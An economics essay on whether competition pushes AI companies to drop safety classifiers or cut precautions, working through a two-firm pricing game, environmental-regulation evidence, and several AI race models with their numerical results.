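Amodei puts classifiers at close to 5% of serving costs for some models, and in the same essay he warns of a prisoner's dilemma. Each company can lower its costs by removing its classifiers, and no rule requires it to keep them. He thinks no company can solve this alone. He suggests industry standards and outside evaluation, and expects that laws may eventually be necessary.

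The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that companies that spend heavily on reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages" compared with those that put speed of development first. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, expects market forces to push companies to release models even when they privately expect serious harm. The expert says the car and chemical industries have behaved this way before.

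The opposing view is that a few percent of cost hardly matters beside the gaps in quality and price between models. No one equally prominent in the industry seems to defend it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) comes closest, arguing that developers are less tempted to skimp on precautions when skimping gains them only a small advantage.

Amodei writes about costs, which affect prices, while the safety report is about speed. A company can be safe from competition on price but still exposed to competition on speed, or the reverse.

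### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B have equally good models and 100 customers each. Each customer pays $1 for service that costs 75 cents to provide, which is roughly the margin of a company that hosts open-weight models. Both companies then add classifiers with a 5% overhead, which raises their cost and price per customer by 3.75 cents. Customers can switch between A and B, but the total stays at 200.

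A higher margin indicates that customers switch less readily. If a small price cut won a lot of customers, A would already have made it. At the most profitable price, cutting one cent from 100 customers' bills costs A $1 and brings in just enough new customers to make up for it. That is four customers if the margin is 25 cents, but only 1.2 if it is 85 cents.

If A drops its classifiers, its most profitable move is to cut its price by two thirds of the saving. B responds by cutting its own price by one third of that amount of saving, even though its costs haven't changed. A is left cheaper by a third of the saving, or 1.25 cents, and wins five of B's customers. In general:

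share of the rival's customers won = v × (serving cost ÷ margin) ÷ 3

Here v is the overhead, and the serving cost and margin are the values before classifiers are added. The table shows A's gross profit for each combination of choices at a 5% overhead.

| | B keeps its classifiers | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its classifiers** | $25.00 | $22.56 |
| **A drops them** | $27.56 | $25.00 |

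A and B each earn more by dropping their classifiers, whatever the other does. If both drop them, competition passes the whole saving on to customers, and each company earns the same $25 as before. Everyone else faces more danger.

In money alone, the companies end up no worse off than when they started, so this isn't quite a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes one if weak safeguards also hurt the companies, for example through lawsuits or lost trust in the whole industry. If each company's decision to drop classifiers cost each of them 50 cents, they would earn $24 each after both had dropped them, but each would still do better by dropping them than by keeping them.

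A company has a reason to keep its classifiers if dropping them would cost it more in fines and lost customers than it would gain. The next table varies the overhead and the margin. Each entry gives the number of B's 100 customers that A wins if only A drops its classifiers, followed by the loss of gross profit that would cancel A's gain.

| Serving cost per $1 of sales | 1% overhead | 5% overhead | 24% overhead |
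|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cents (like Anthropic in early 2026) | 0.06; 0.1% | 0.3; 0.6% | 1.4; 2.8% |
| 75 cents (a host of open-weight models) | 1; 2% | 5; 9% | 24; 35% |
| 88 cents (like Anthropic in early 2025) | 2.4; 5% | 12; 21% | 59; 60% |

For a leader with an 85% margin, a 5% yearly chance of a fine of 10% of revenue costs about 0.6% of gross profit on average. That is just enough to cancel the gain from dropping classifiers with a 5% overhead. For the host, the fine costs 2% of gross profit on average, far less than it would gain by dropping them. The same fine can therefore deter a leader from dropping its classifiers but not a host. With the newest classifiers, which have a 1% overhead, the host's gain would also be about 2%, and the fine would roughly cancel it.

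The penalty needed to keep a host from dropping its classifiers also depends on what its rival does. With a 24% overhead, a penalty of 35% of gross profit is enough to stop the host from dropping them first. If its rival has already dropped them, the penalty must be 42%. Between those two levels, each company would keep its classifiers as long as the other did, so a promise between them could hold without a law. With a 5% overhead, this range almost disappears.

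The game also supports part of the opposing view. If customers would pay 10 cents more for A's model because it is better, that quality advantage affects market shares as much as a 10-cent cost saving. At an 85% margin, it wins A about four of B's customers, while dropping classifiers with a 5% overhead wins A 0.3. Two hosts of the same open-weight model have no quality gap that could outweigh the saving.

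The game leaves out fixed costs. Saving on safety staff or research raises profit but doesn't change the most profitable price, because it doesn't make another request cheaper to serve. A company may spend that saving on a better model, which would affect its sales later.

### When customers pay for safety themselves

Competition can also increase spending on safety, if the businesses that buy a model pay for its mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The developer and the businesses can both pay for extra safety training, which makes such mistakes less common but has diminishing returns.

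Having fewer accidents lowers a business's costs and means it can take sales from its rivals. Businesses therefore tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. If doubling safety training halved the accident rate, then by Tsoy's formulas two businesses with very similar products (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1) would aim for about 35% more training than would maximise their combined profit.

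The developer may spend too little on safety because it has to share the benefits with its customers. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, charges by subscription, and has to quadruple its general safety data to double the data's usefulness to a customer. If the customers also do some safety training, the developer does only a quarter of the training that would maximise industry profit.

These results depend on the assumptions that the buyer bears the cost of accidents and that extra safety training never makes the AI model less useful. Those assumptions fit safeguards that customers want anyway, such as protection against hijacked agents, but not a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons, because most of the people it protects aren't customers. Tsoy's economic model leaves out catastrophic risks, so its results are no reason to expect competition to preserve the safeguards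 Amodei worries about.

### What environmental rules did to factories

Economists have studied for decades whether companies that pay to protect the public lose business to those that don't. *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues, 1995) reviewed studies of net exports, trade flows and where companies build plants. The estimated effects were small, statistically insignificant or dependent on the method used, and the review found little support for the common belief that environmental rules badly damage competitiveness.

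Later research found clearer harm. Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed this research in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017) and concluded that regulation can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run and affect where companies put their plants. The harm falls mainly on industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, and it is small compared with general trends in production. The rules also encourage cleaner inventions, but the benefits don't seem large enough to cover the regulated companies' costs.

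For one of the newer estimates, Greenstone, List and Syverson used nearly 1.2 million observations of American plants from 1972 to 1993 in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*. Stricter air-quality rules were associated with about 2.6% lower productivity at polluting plants that stayed open. Getting 2.6% less output from the same inputs makes each unit cost about 2.7% more, which is within the 1.5% to 3.6% of price that a follower could save by skipping AI safeguards. The estimate covers only surviving plants, so it may miss the worst cases.

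Europe's carbon market is a more encouraging example. According to the OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*, the scheme cut carbon emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012, and its effects on companies' economic results were insignificant or positive.

One common explanation for such weak effects is that pollution control is a small share of a company's costs. The opposing view of AI safeguards rests on the same reasoning. Levinson and Taylor, in *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*, accept that the effect may be small but doubt that it is zero. They also note that some studies find effects in an unexpected direction, which small costs can't explain. Studies may therefore find no effect because it is hard to measure.

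The comparison with factories may understate the effect on AI companies. A steelmaker has to build a plant elsewhere to escape a rule, while a business can often switch AI models by changing some software. Environmental rules also apply to all the plants in an area, but many AI safeguards are voluntary, so a leader's closest rival can drop them without moving. High margins reduce the effect, because they let a leader absorb a cost that might force a steelmaker to raise its price.

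The largest difference between AI and an industry like steel is how much delay matters. A chimney filter makes each tonne of steel more expensive, but a customer can still use steel that arrives a month late. An AI developer with a four-month lead loses a quarter of it by launching a month late. Research on trade and plant location can help estimate the effect of a 3% cost difference, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of a delay.

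### Safety as lost time

Armstrong and colleagues built a simple model of a race in which precautions slow a team down. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance of a disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

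Two more numbers determine how much risk the teams take: the number of teams, n, and their enmity, e. Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, every team chooses

s = µ/(e·n), or full safety if µ is at least e·n

Full safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so a high µ means that this loss is small compared with the differences in capability between teams. Suppose those differences span 12 months of progress. If full safety takes one month, µ is 12, and five bitter rivals (e = 1) all take full precautions. If it takes four months, the length of time Anthropic held back Mythos, µ is 3. Safety then falls to 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

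This conversion into months is rough, but it distinguishes higher serving costs from long delays. Classifiers that add 1% to 5% to serving costs hardly slow a developer down, so µ would be very large and the model would predict full precautions. Long delays could lead teams to skip some precautions, but fewer teams or less hostility would reduce that risk. With two teams instead of five, or an enmity of 0.5 instead of 1, the teams would take full precautions even if doing so delayed them by four months.

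In this example, the race becomes more dangerous as teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. With µ at 3 and five bitter rivals, the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 50% if each team knows its own capability, and to 54% if every team knows everyone's. A team with a narrow lead takes more risks when it can see how close its rival is. AI developers are probably closest to the 54% case, since public rankings compare their models every week, although the rankings leave out models that companies keep private.

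Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. The key equation is

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

The parameter A measures how productive safety work is, and the exponent α measures how quickly it responds to more compute. Performance depends in the same way on the compute devoted to it, with exponent β. θ sets the "safety tax". When θ is high, each improvement in performance makes the system much harder to keep safe.

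With identical developers, cheaper compute makes the world safer only if θ is below α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and developers double the compute they use for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19%. If θ is 1.5, they fall by 16%, because the improvement in performance adds more risk than the extra safety compute removes. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims numerically for many parameter values but did not prove them in general.

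Some AI safeguards may fall below this threshold and others above it. The overhead of Anthropic's classifiers dropped from 24% to about 1% while its models improved, which fits a low θ for screening, although a rise in A could also explain the drop. Testing models and researching how to control them seem to get harder as models improve, which suggests a higher θ. The paper also notes that θ can be low or even negative if buyers reject unsafe products, as they probably would with self-driving cars.

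In the model, a very large government subsidy to one developer makes everyone safer, because that developer gets so far ahead that it can be careful. A moderate subsidy can reduce safety when safety is hard to combine with performance. If cheap computing helps a follower catch up without giving it a secure lead, both the follower and the leader may put more into performance at the expense of safety.

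### A race with no prices

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies a race between three companies like the one in Gan's earlier model. Each chooses how much compute to spend on capability research, with safety fixed at 5%. Revenue from customers doesn't count towards a company's goal, so a lower price can't help it win.

The three companies compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value at the end of the race. Arriving a month before a rival improves a company's odds against that rival by about 8%, and arriving a year before multiplies them by 2.5. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

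Each company compares the danger it would avoid by taking another month with what the month would cost it. At the racing speed, one more month would reduce cumulative danger by 8.3% on Gan's scale, but competing companies still won't wait. Their threshold for accepting a delay has three parts:

- 0.25% for getting its reward a month later.
- 0.5% for ignoring the danger that falls on the other two companies.
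- 7.5% for the worse chance of winning the prize.

A common rule for all three companies would leave only the 0.25%. The race would then take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. If the prize no longer depended on speed but each company still ignored the danger to the others, the race would take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%.

By that comparison, the prize explains 91% of the extra danger. But if companies first had to take into account the danger to everyone, and the prize were removed afterwards, it would explain only 39%. The average of the two is 65%, which drops to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Gan also chose the value of a head start so that companies would put half of their compute into research, so the paper shows how strong the pressure to be early would have to be to explain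 a race that fast, but doesn't measure how strong it is.

The same formulas give a rough estimate of how much safety work delays a company. If one company moved the 5% of its compute that it uses for safety into capability research, it would finish about 16 days sooner. Its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33.3% to 34.2%, but it would learn about safety only half as fast. Finishing one month late would lower its chance of winning to 31.7%, and finishing four months late would lower it to 27%.

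Those two delays would reduce the company's expected reward by 2.5% and 9.5%, if it survived to collect it. Classifiers cost Anthropic between 0.15% and 0.7% of revenue. Shares of reward and shares of revenue aren't directly comparable, but these figures suggest that a company racing for a prize would give up the savings from skipping classifiers to avoid even a short delay. A company that holds back a finished product while continuing its research would lose less than the model implies.

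Requiring more safety work doesn't remove the pressure to be early. In the model, if every company had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but companies would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%. That would leave no compute for customers, so a company that needs their money to pay for its computers couldn't do it. The model probably exaggerates this reaction because it ignores revenue.

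Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed, so in his model it doesn't slow the race.

### Would a larger danger stop the race?

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that companies wouldn't slow down even if the possible disaster were very bad. If a company waits and its rival deploys a dangerous system, the company suffers the same catastrophe as if it had deployed the system itself. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect the company's decision, which depends only on the reward for being first.

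Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players decide before a race whether to develop AI safely. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan's players are already racing and expect their rival to continue, so restraint by one of them does not protect anyone.

Tan's conclusion depends on the runner-up getting almost nothing. This assumption doesn't fit today's market, where Z.ai has doubled its revenue every year while selling models behind the frontier. It might fit a later race for AI that gives its owner a decisive military or economic advantage. Tan proposes making companies liable for the harm they cause, or making the winner share the prize. Both change the reward for being first, while making safeguards cheaper would barely change it.

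In Gan's model, restraint by one company does reduce the chance of catastrophe somewhat, because the others can take slightly less risk without falling behind. If one company cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies.
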